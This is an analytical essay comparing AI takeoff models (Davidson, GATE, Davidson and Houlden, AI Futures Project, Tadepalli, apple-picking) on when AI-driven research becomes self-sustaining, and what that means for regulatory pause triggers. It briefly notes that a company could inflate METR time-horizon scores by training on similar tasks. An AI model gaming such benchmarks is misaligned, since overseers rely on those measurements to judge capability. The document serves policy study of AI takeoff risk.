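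Full automation might take a company past that point in one step. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, far more than 120 times its human staff. If σ were 0.83 or lower, research would jump towards its ceiling and then slow as ideas became harder to find. Any self-sustaining acceleration would have to happen earlier, while AI systems were doing only part of the work. The crossing level, if there were one, would therefore be below full automation.

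Compute therefore leaves the crossing level unchanged only if thinking can readily replace it, or if the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as software improves and r stays above one after correcting for this. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the crossing moves up, or disappears if r is too low. In the toy model, it exists only until algorithms catch up with what the chips can support. Gundlach and colleagues add that if most gains depend on scale, regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. A government could then slow AI research by restricting chips even if it had missed the crossing.

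## Where takeoff models place the crossing

A takeoff model simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. Researchers built the five models below mostly to forecast dates and speeds rather than to locate the crossing level. Only some of the models contain a crossing, and its position depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

In several of these models, companies can also add staff, chips and money, so progress can accelerate even if the research loop doesn't sustain itself. We have to hold those inputs fixed to find the crossing.

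### Automating research one task at a time

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI systems would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. He measured capability by effective compute, which is the physical compute used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. More effective compute lets AI systems do more tasks, including tasks in AI research. This leads to better software and chips, which increase effective compute further.

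Davidson's best guess was that automating all tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of nearly 100,000-fold. A comparison of brain size and IQ suggests a gap of only about 100-fold. He considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

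When AI systems can do half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. The AI systems may also do far more work on their half than people did. This could raise the total gain to at most eightfold, under Davidson's assumption about how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67). In general, under this assumption, automating a share x of the tasks speeds up research by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³.

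Davidson used returns to research of 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, both fitted to historical research spending. In the median simulation, the share of tasks AI could automate rose from 20% to 100% in about three years for the whole economy and about four for AI research. For the whole economy, a tenth of the simulations took less than a year and another tenth took more than 12. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, crossing the gap took five years when AI systems helped with the research and would have taken about 12 with human investment alone.

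Some of the acceleration in the model comes from outside the research loop. Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks. More people and money then enter the field, and the labour and equipment devoted to hardware research start growing by about 17% a year instead of 4%. This speeds up progress even if the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself, so the start of the acceleration would be a poor guide to the crossing.

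Davidson doesn't state his results in terms of a crossing, but we can use his numbers to estimate one roughly. Hold human staff and chips fixed, and suppose that the automated share of research tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute grows 10,000-fold. Suppose also that AI labour is plentiful, which fits Davidson's finding that the compute to run AI systems rarely limits automation. The calculation then has three steps:

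1. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the automated share by 20 percentage points. A 1% gain in software therefore raises it by about 0.09 points.
2. If the speed-up follows 1/(1−x)³, the same 1% gain raises research effort by about 0.26/(1−x)%. That is 0.5% when AI systems do half the tasks and 1.3% when they do four-fifths.
3. With r = 1.25, progress accelerates by itself when a 1% gain in software raises research effort by more than 0.8%. This happens once AI systems do about 67% of the tasks.

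This is well below the nearly 100% in the earlier illustration with very fast AI systems, which held the automated share fixed.

The crossing point depends on how quickly automation spreads, which the calculation represents with a thinly supported guess of a 10,000-fold gap. A 100-million-fold gap would move the crossing up to about 84% of tasks, while a tenfold gap would let the loop sustain itself when AI systems do only 20%. The calculation also omits the compute needed for experiments, which Davidson's full model includes. Accounting for it would raise the required share.

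Progress can accelerate for a while even when r is below one. At r = 0.8, the same calculation gives self-sustaining acceleration once AI systems do about 79% of research tasks. The acceleration ends when no human tasks are left to automate, and progress on a fixed stock of chips then slows.

The model's forecast dates are outdated. With Davidson's settings, it predicted that AI would become able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

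### Feedback through the economy in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also measures capability in effective compute and automates tasks gradually, but its feedback runs through the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. AI systems can then do more of the world's work, and the larger economy can invest more in AI. A hypothetical planner sets investment to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. Investing very quickly costs more because chip factories and supply chains take time to expand.

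In *GATE*, software improves according to Jones's law, with spending as the only research input and no separate term for AI researchers. If spending is frozen and ideas get harder to find, software progress slows at every level of capability, even when AI systems can do every task. The model therefore has no crossing for software alone. Epoch AI wrote the equation this way to keep the model simple, so the result isn't evidence that AI researchers couldn't sustain their own progress.

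AI Futures Project describes both GATE and Davidson's 2023 model as splitting AI research into tasks and then automating them. The description fits Davidson's model better, because in GATE's research equations, automation can speed up research only by making more money available for it.

Feedback through the economy could still produce a crossing. Suppose, for simplicity, that software research receives a fixed share of economic output, and that a 1% gain in software raises output by e%. With the exponents from Jones's law, the extra spending raises the growth rate of software by λ × e%, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it by β%. Progress accelerates if λ × e is greater than β. With invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, output would have to rise by more than 0.83% for each 1% gain in software. The rise is likely to be far smaller while AI systems do little of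 the world's work, so this crossing would come late. Including the model's hardware improvements would make it come earlier, and its position depends on the settings the user chooses.

*GATE* also lets inference compute substitute for training compute, which complicates any capability scale based on training. A company can often get the results of a better model by running a weaker one for longer, for example by having it generate many solutions and choosing the best. Epoch AI estimates that 100 times as much inference compute can replace between 10 and 100 times as much training compute, though only within limits. A trigger based on the size of the largest training run could therefore miss a company that reached the same research ability by using more inference compute.

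### Starting from full automation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* covers only the period after full automation, so its crossing level is an assumption. Progress accelerates by itself immediately if r exceeds one when the simulation starts, and otherwise never does.

Davidson and Houlden model full automation by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises the amount of thinking 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They run the simulation many times, each time drawing four inputs at random from specified ranges.

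| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of speed for each doubling of parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Their r already accounts for the limited weight of thinking relative to experiments, so its critical value is still one even though half the research input is compute. Their median of 1.2 comes from the adjustments to past data described earlier.

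The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress about 2.8 times as fast. Making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by about another 5.5, a larger gain because one fast thinker doesn't repeat her own work. The combined speed-up is 15. Five AI researchers in a survey gave estimates that imply a speed-up of about 10-fold when asked for the total directly and 28-fold when asked about separate sources of improvement. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest gains.

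They estimate the distance to the limits by starting from human learning, which takes roughly 10^24 computing operations over a lifetime. If training the first system able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain, such as better teaching material and learning algorithms free of biological constraints. They admit that much of this is guesswork.

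The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability as well as cost, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. At the median values, the second takes only about 3% less time. r falls with every doubling and reaches one about a sixth of the way to the limits, after a gain of just under two orders of magnitude, and progress then starts to slow. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration therefore begins at full automation and ends with most of the possible software improvement still ahead.

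In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, AI advances within one year by at least as much as it would in three years at the recent rate. In 18%, it advances by at least ten years' worth. They round these figures to 60% and 20% and warn against trusting the exact numbers. They assume that software accounted for about half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress on fixed chips requires six years' worth of software progress.

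The initial jump in the speed of software progress could produce nearly the same results without any further acceleration, so the 60% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, though the paper also puts that at about 60%. If software progress became six times as fast and stayed at that speed, six years of software progress would take one year. Under the paper's distribution, a jump that large has about a 60% chance. Ten years of overall progress would require a 20-fold jump, which has about a 17% chance. In the full simulation, runs that accelerate further and runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out.

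Three years of progress could therefore happen in one year even if r stayed below one throughout. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI systems gradually speed up research before full automation, and reached the same broad conclusion that compressing three years of progress into one is likely but compressing ten years into one is not.

### Better judgement as a separate source of acceleration

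The models so far treat AI researchers mainly as a quantity of labour. The AI Futures Project separates coding from research taste, its term for judgement about research. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, while better taste helps it choose research directions and experiments, and learn more from the results.

The difference between faster coding and better research taste matters when chips are scarce. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and five of them lead to improvements. Even instant coding can't get it past 100 experiments, but better research taste could raise the useful results from five to 20 with the same chips. AI Futures Project therefore expects coding to matter less and less once it is automated, and thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion would come mainly from better research taste.

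The model has several milestones. An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human's research taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. Artificial superintelligence, a later milestone, exceeds the best people at almost every cognitive task by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

Progress in the model comes from a growing supply of compute and human labour as well as from AI systems. To isolate the feedback from judgement, AI Futures Project asks whether a "taste-only singularity" would occur, in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last even if compute and coding don't improve. Let m be the number of times the value of research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Let β again describe how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition follows in four steps:

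1. With chips fixed, a doubling of software efficiency doubles effective compute.
2. The value of research taste then rises by a factor of 2^m. Since nothing else improves, research effort rises by the same factor.
3. Ideas have also become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^β.
4. Overall, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(m−β), so progress accelerates when m is greater than β.

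If m is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when β is 0.4, and about 7% more when β is 0.6. The condition is a special case of the earlier three-term condition, in which the return to research is 1/β and the other two terms multiply to m. It is useful for a trigger because m could in principle be measured by comparing how well successive models choose experiments, whereas the number of AI researchers doesn't measure their judgement.

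With Lifland's parameter choices, 38% of simulations meet the condition for a taste-only singularity. The model gives a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. Some simulations therefore reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity, while in others the acceleration fades until more compute becomes available. Lifland's own estimates are 30% within one year and 60% within three. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

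The condition m > β describes what happens once AI systems' judgement guides the research, but it doesn't specify a capability level. While people still choose experiments better than AI systems do, improvements in AI taste may add little. If the condition holds, the crossing would probably come around the superhuman AI researcher, after coding is automated, though other feedback, such as faster coding, could make it come earlier. Its position in each simulation would depend on how good AI taste was when the automated coder arrived, and AI Futures Project has much less data on taste than on coding.

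For coding, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon and uses a guess at the horizon an automated coder would need. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model as extremely sensitive to this part. Changing the parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note argues that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle that parameter, and that direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research would give a narrower range.

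METR's simpler model doesn't separate research taste from software engineering and, according to the note, should be used to forecast when automation arrives, not how fast progress goes afterwards. AI Futures Project's model is therefore more useful for finding a crossing, though its dates are less certain. It also suggests a problem with a trigger based on a coding time horizon, since two AI systems with the same horizon could differ in research taste, and only the one with better judgement might make the loop self-sustaining.

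### When sectors sustain each other

Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model links software, hardware and the rest of the economy. Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips support more software research, and higher output pays for both. Growth in the model can be explosive even if no sector could sustain its acceleration on its own. Whether it is explosive depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that contains the strength of every link.

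The table illustrates this with a simplified two-sector example that uses invented numbers. Each number is the percentage by which technology in one sector eventually rises when technology in another (or the same) sector rises by 1%. The numbers already account for ideas getting harder to find.

| | From a 1% gain in software | From a 1% gain in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on software | 0.8% | 0.2% |
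| Effect on hardware | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Neither software nor hardware can sustain its acceleration alone, because each gain leads to a smaller one and the gains die away. A 2% software gain leads to another 1.6% and then 1.28%, while a 3% hardware gain leads to another 2.1% and then 1.47%.

Now let both sectors improve together, starting with the same gains of 2% in software and 3% in hardware:

- Software gains 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2% in the next round.
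- Hardware gains 0.6 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3%.

Both gains are 10% larger than before. In the next round they grow by another 10%, to 2.42% and 3.63%. This common growth factor, 1.1, is the largest eigenvalue. Because it exceeds one, the two sectors accelerate together. Other starting gains would settle into the same 2:3 ratio after a few rounds.

When neither of two sectors can sustain itself alone, progress accelerates if the product of their cross-links is larger than the product of the amounts by which each sector alone falls short of one. Here the first product is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the second is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so progress accelerates. If a government halved the effect of better hardware on software, for example by restricting deliveries of new chips, the first product would fall to 0.06 and the eigenvalue to exactly one.

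The example also shows how the network can lower the crossing level. In the earlier Cobb–Douglas case, software's effect on itself was f × r, where f is the share of research effort that AI systems supply. At r = 1.2, an effect of 0.8 corresponds to a share of 67%, and software alone would become self-sustaining at 83%. With the hardware links in the table unchanged, the two sectors together reach the critical value when software's effect on itself is only 0.6, a share of 50%.

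This condition depends on several sectors at once, so it has no single crossing level on a scale that measures only AI models. The same AI systems might put a company above the critical value if AI also designs chips, but below it if people design them. Davidson and colleagues derive the condition from their model but have to assume how far automation has spread, as they did in the six-year simulation described earlier.

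The eigenvalue doesn't determine how long each round of the feedback loop takes, and hardware rounds take much longer than software rounds. Ord argues that recent work neglects this generation time. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any date. For example, if each round takes a month and efficiency doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third and so on, growth keeps accelerating but efficiency is always finite. A model that omits these delays could therefore place the crossing correctly but underestimate the time from there to extreme capabilities.

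### The five models compared

The table lists each model's crossing point for self-sustaining acceleration, without counting growth in staff or investment from outside. The 67% for Davidson's 2023 model comes from the rough calculation above and is not a result he published.

| Model | Capability measure | Crossing level | Assumption or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute, converted into a share of tasks | About 67% of research tasks at his best-guess values, before allowing for experiments | A result of the assumed returns, bottlenecks and spread of automation |
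| *GATE* | Effective compute from training, extended by inference | None for software alone; through the economy, it depends on the settings | The absence of a software crossing is an assumption |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software level, starting at full automation | Full automation, if r exceeds one | Assumption |
| AI Futures Project | Coding time horizon and research taste | No fixed level; for taste alone, probably around the superhuman AI researcher if m exceeds β | Depends on the simulation and on estimates of m and β |
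| Davidson and colleagues | Automated share of work in each sector | Any combination of shares that raises the largest eigenvalue above the critical value | The condition is a result; the shares are assumptions |

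## Whether there is a single level to find

Most takeoff models describe the state of AI with one number, such as effective compute. If progress becomes self-sustaining in such a model, it does so at some value of that number, which a rule could in principle specify. Tadepalli thinks one number is not enough, because AI systems can improve as researchers in two ways, and neither can replace the other. He defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency as the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Benjamin Jones draws a similar distinction for scientific research in general.

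These definitions differ from everyday use. If a new model writes better code than the last one at the same cost, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, because he assumes that doing a task better is equivalent to doing it more cheaply. Capability in his sense rises only when AI systems can do a task that previously required a person.

### Why capability and efficiency each fail alone

If AI systems become more efficient but never learn new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the whole project, as in the earlier coding example. In Tadepalli's model the limit on research effort is:

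highest possible effort = human researchers ÷ (human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

His value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution σ gives an exponent of about 2.6. The limit rises only if AI systems take over more tasks.

Now suppose the opposite, that AI systems learn to do more tasks but become no more efficient. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers when AI systems can handle 90% of the tasks, they still do the work of 1,000 when the systems can handle 99%, but that work is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and their progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find.

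Two conditions follow. Let a 1% advance in AI technology raise efficiency by η% and shrink the human-only share of tasks by μ%. With λ for duplication of effort and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, as before, self-sustaining acceleration requires both:

- efficiency returns: λ × η ÷ β > 1
- capability returns: λ × μ ÷ ((1−σ) × β) > 1

In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the outcome. If it is 1.07, each 1% increase in cumulative research (after allowing for duplication) raises the growth rate by 0.07%. If it is 0.8, the same increase lowers the growth rate by 0.2%. An explosion is possible in this model even though AI systems never do every task. Whether one happens depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks and how fast AI labour grows.

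### Turning a time horizon into a share of research

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI systems can do. Anthropic has sorted its own work into 378 categories and rated them, but it has released only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates how quickly the automated share grows from METR's time horizon, in three steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them, and assume that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the fraction of researchers' working hours that goes into tasks shorter than the horizon.
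2. Assume that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern with a long tail that also fits large incomes. Beyond a certain length T, the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).
3. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the work that remains.

For example, if people still had to do half the work at a horizon of four hours, they would have to do 20% at eight hours, 8% at 16 and 3% at 32.

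The estimate of k comes from only 15 METR tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k to 0.52, which means each doubling automates 30% of the remaining work. Data on software developers fixing problems in their own projects give a k of 1.87, which means each doubling automates 73%.

METR's tasks are also not a sample of AI researchers' daily work. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the hours in Tadepalli's data. If that were true of AI research, his curve would imply that a model with a 16-hour horizon could do about 88% of it. Anthropic's figure for work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision was 26% in August. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to rule out using this curve to convert a time horizon into a trigger level. Tadepalli's conditions depend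 only on how fast the human-only share shrinks, so they could still be right even if the starting share is wrong.

The assumption of a sharp cut-off is crude too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR reads the horizon off a fitted curve in which the chance of success changes gradually with task length, so a model fails at some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* doubts that human time is a common measure of difficulty. Discovering the laws of electromagnetism was hard, but not obviously in the same way as a long programming job. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. A company could raise its score there, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar tasks.

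### How close the two conditions are to being met

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent growth rates. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing on a fixed stock of chips. With k at 1.31 and σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

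He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and he thinks such noisy data about past AI development can't support a precise probability. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of draws.

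The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, and all the other inputs together account for 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. In the 20% of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, the two conditions never held together. In the 20% with the fastest, they held together 85% of the time.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Used alone, three of them would put the efficiency returns between 1.07 and 1.36. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues' work on algorithms, counts only improvements that don't depend on larger computers, and would put the returns at about 0.1. It lowers Tadepalli's average a little, but almost none of his 200,000 simulated draws come near it. If most past gains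 would have been impossible on a fixed stock of chips, 49% is much too high.

The model also leaves out experimental compute, which sceptics consider the most important bottleneck. Tadepalli tests a faster growth rate for research effort that includes this compute, though he treats it as an extreme case. With that rate and his central estimate of efficiency progress, the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. In another way, his model is too pessimistic. It counts research taste beyond the best human's only as an efficiency gain, though AI Futures Project considers such taste very important.

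### What the two conditions imply for a trigger level

In Tadepalli's model, the long-run outcome depends on how fast capability and efficiency improve, not on reaching any particular level. He assumes both respond to better technology at constant rates, so the two conditions hold either at every level of capability or at none. An AI system with a 100-hour time horizon would be no closer to meeting them than one with a 10-hour horizon.

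Progress can still speed up or slow down along the way. Suppose a company has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, its AI systems can do half the research tasks and supply ten times as much labour as its people, and capability returns are 3.45 but efficiency returns are only 0.8. According to Tadepalli's formulas (with no duplication of effort), progress speeds up at first, because AI labour is plentiful and each newly automated task removes a human bottleneck. The growth rate peaks at about 1.8 times its starting value, when AI systems can do almost 90% of the tasks. Progress then slows down, because few bottlenecks remain and AI labour is growing too slowly to sustain the growth rate. It returns to its starting pace once AI systems are about 30 times as efficient as at the start.

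The point at which acceleration begins also differs between companies. Suppose two companies have the same AI systems, which can again do half the tasks, and both have Tadepalli's central returns of 1.07 and 3.45. One has enough chips for its AI systems to supply ten times as much labour as its staff, and its progress is already accelerating. The other has fewer chips, and its AI systems supply only as much labour as its staff. There, automating more tasks mainly spreads scarce AI labour more thinly. Progress slows until AI labour has grown to about 14 times human labour, by which time AI systems can do about 98% of the tasks. (Tadepalli doesn't report these examples, but they follow from his formulas.)

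A rule based only on what the AI systems can do would treat the two companies alike. To tell them apart, a regulator would also need to know how much inference compute each company devotes to research and how many researchers it employs.

### Acceleration in skills that are easy to check

Measuring capability may also require more than one scale, because the narrow ability to improve algorithms could accelerate before the broad abilities the economy depends on. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics, games and much of programming. Improving algorithms is partly that kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

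Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from better algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues express this by adding a term to the loop strength. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself. If each 1% gain in efficiency also reduces the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%, the sum for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so they keep improving, but at a falling rate. This could happen if they depended on data that better algorithms can't replace, such as records of how people do jobs that no computer can grade.

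A narrow acceleration might spread to other capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built to score well on research tests might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. That algorithm could quickly improve the broad capabilities too. A trigger based on narrow research skills would give earlier warning of this, but it might also cause a pause over an acceleration that never spread.

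### Growth spurts when AI improves only some algorithms

The growth spurts mentioned earlier end when the parts of AI development that AI can't improve become the main limit on progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where changes are cheap to test, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers from it. New model designs are expensive to test, so gains there would probably be smaller.

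A simple case with invented numbers shows how soon a spurt can end. Suppose developing a model takes 100 units of compute, and AI systems can improve only the step that uses 90 of them. Let s be that step's share of the total. Suppose a 1% gain in overall efficiency raises the rate of discovery for this step by 1.5%, and that earlier discoveries about it contribute a further 0.2 to the feedback. Overall efficiency then accelerates as long as:

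0.2 + 1.5 × s − (1 − s) > 1

The term is subtracted because each improvement to the step reduces its share of the total. At the start, s is 0.9 and the left side is 1.45, well above the critical value. The condition fails once s falls below 0.72. At that point the improvable step uses about 26 units of compute and the whole process about 36, so overall efficiency is about 2.8 times its original value.

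If AI systems later learned to improve the step that uses the other ten units, another spurt could begin. Loop strength could therefore rise above one several times as AI systems become more capable. The crossing level is where it first does so, and the acceleration there might be small and brief.

### Why agents may run out of improvements they can find

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and people can reach all of them but pick more slowly. If q is the share within the agents' reach, then:

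share of apples left = q × e^(−(human search + agent search)) + (1−q) × e^(−human search)

Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, 40 of them within the agents' reach, and people have already picked half at every height. That leaves 20 low apples and 30 high ones. Agents can soon pick the 20, but twice as many agents still can't reach the other 30. People then carry on from a better position, picking the same proportion of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. Each new generation of models therefore brings a one-off jump instead of a lasting increase in the pace of research. Total progress may still look smooth, because companies release models often.

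The early evidence fits this picture fairly well. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy considered the gains real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty also looked at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. According to an earlier note from METR (2026), 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two contributions by AI systems saved about 1% each.

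In July, METR (2026) tested the idea more directly. It gave several models up to $10,000 each, mostly for experiments, to improve on a NanoGPT record from March. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% speedup. It defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent, and found values of up to $3,300. Human work on the contest has cost about $250,000 in total.

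The value for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from $120 to $14,400, depending on how much an hour of human work achieves. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on unnecessary experiments, though fixing this probably wouldn't have produced much larger speedups. The test covered agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much they help human researchers. The test is also somewhat dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists three newer models that METR didn't test: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

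A loop can sustain itself even if gains run out within each generation, because the improvements also help to build the next generation, which can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty find that without human help the loop sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. Suppose each apple raises the next generation's reach by 0.4 centimetres. Where the tree has three new apples per centimetre, a gain of one centimetre leads to a gain of 1.2 centimetres, and the gains grow. Where it has only two, the next gain is 0.8 centimetres, and the gains shrink.

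In the apple-picking model, improvements could easily be dense at some heights of the tree and sparse at others. Agents might then accelerate through the easy improvements, stall, and accelerate again once people had made the discoveries in between. This can't happen in Tadepalli's model, because each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. Tadepalli criticises the apple-picking model for treating AI labour as unlimited. Cunningham and Shetty call their version with feedback a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how many improvements lie at each height.

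### Why a temporary acceleration could still justify action

An acceleration can be dangerous even if it eventually stops. Cunningham and colleagues write that even a locally self-sustaining acceleration "would be notable", and most of the harms they expect come from speed. Regulators and courts may not keep up, and safety researchers would have less time to find problems in one model before the next arrives. A company with a small technical lead could also gain a large advantage over its rivals, or even over governments.

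Small growth spurts make a weaker case for a pause. A 2.8-fold gain is about what algorithmic progress already brings in a year, and a rule that stopped all frontier development each time a small spurt began would be costly and probably short-lived. But a regulator could not easily tell the start of a small spurt from the start of something much larger, because loop strength would be above one in both cases.

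## How far current systems are from the crossing, and how wide the range is

The most direct estimate of how close AI research is to sustaining itself comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They put numbers into the three-term condition, in which progress accelerates when the return to research, the response of research effort to capability and the response of capability to efficiency multiply to more than one. They have almost no data on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong that response would have to be:

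1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples every year. So do the staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips. If inference compute still takes up little of the research budget, research effort triples too, and the return to research r is about 1.
2. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. Dividing by ln 2 gives a response of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal gain in compute.
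3. The response of research effort therefore has to exceed 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. In other words, one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether gains are that large, Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research did not meet the condition over this period. To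 average 15% per point, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR and describe it as a first draft. One weakness is that it combines the productivity gain from Mythos Preview with the ECI score of Opus 4.8, a different model. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is below 9%.

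Other data support the 15% figure fairly well. With steady growth, the return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Multiplying this by the response of capability to efficiency gives the ECI points that software adds each year, divided by the growth of effort. The required gain per point is the inverse of that ratio. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, and Tadepalli cites a breakdown that attributes 52% of capability growth to software, or 7.8 points a year. A yearly tripling of research effort is 1.10 in logarithms, and 1.10 / 7.8 is 0.14. This check isn't fully independent, because the breakdown and the ECI come from the same research, but it avoids measuring algorithmic efficiency.

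### How much AI speeds up research

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about what it asked its staff. A fourfold gain could mean that AI helps as much as having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. It could also mean that the tasks employees now do would take four times as long without AI. That is a weaker claim, because employees would skip some of those tasks if AI hadn't made them easy. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence, that AI helps about as much as making everyone 1.55 times as fast.

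METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to save a lot of time building something the project barely needed, such as an interactive dashboard.

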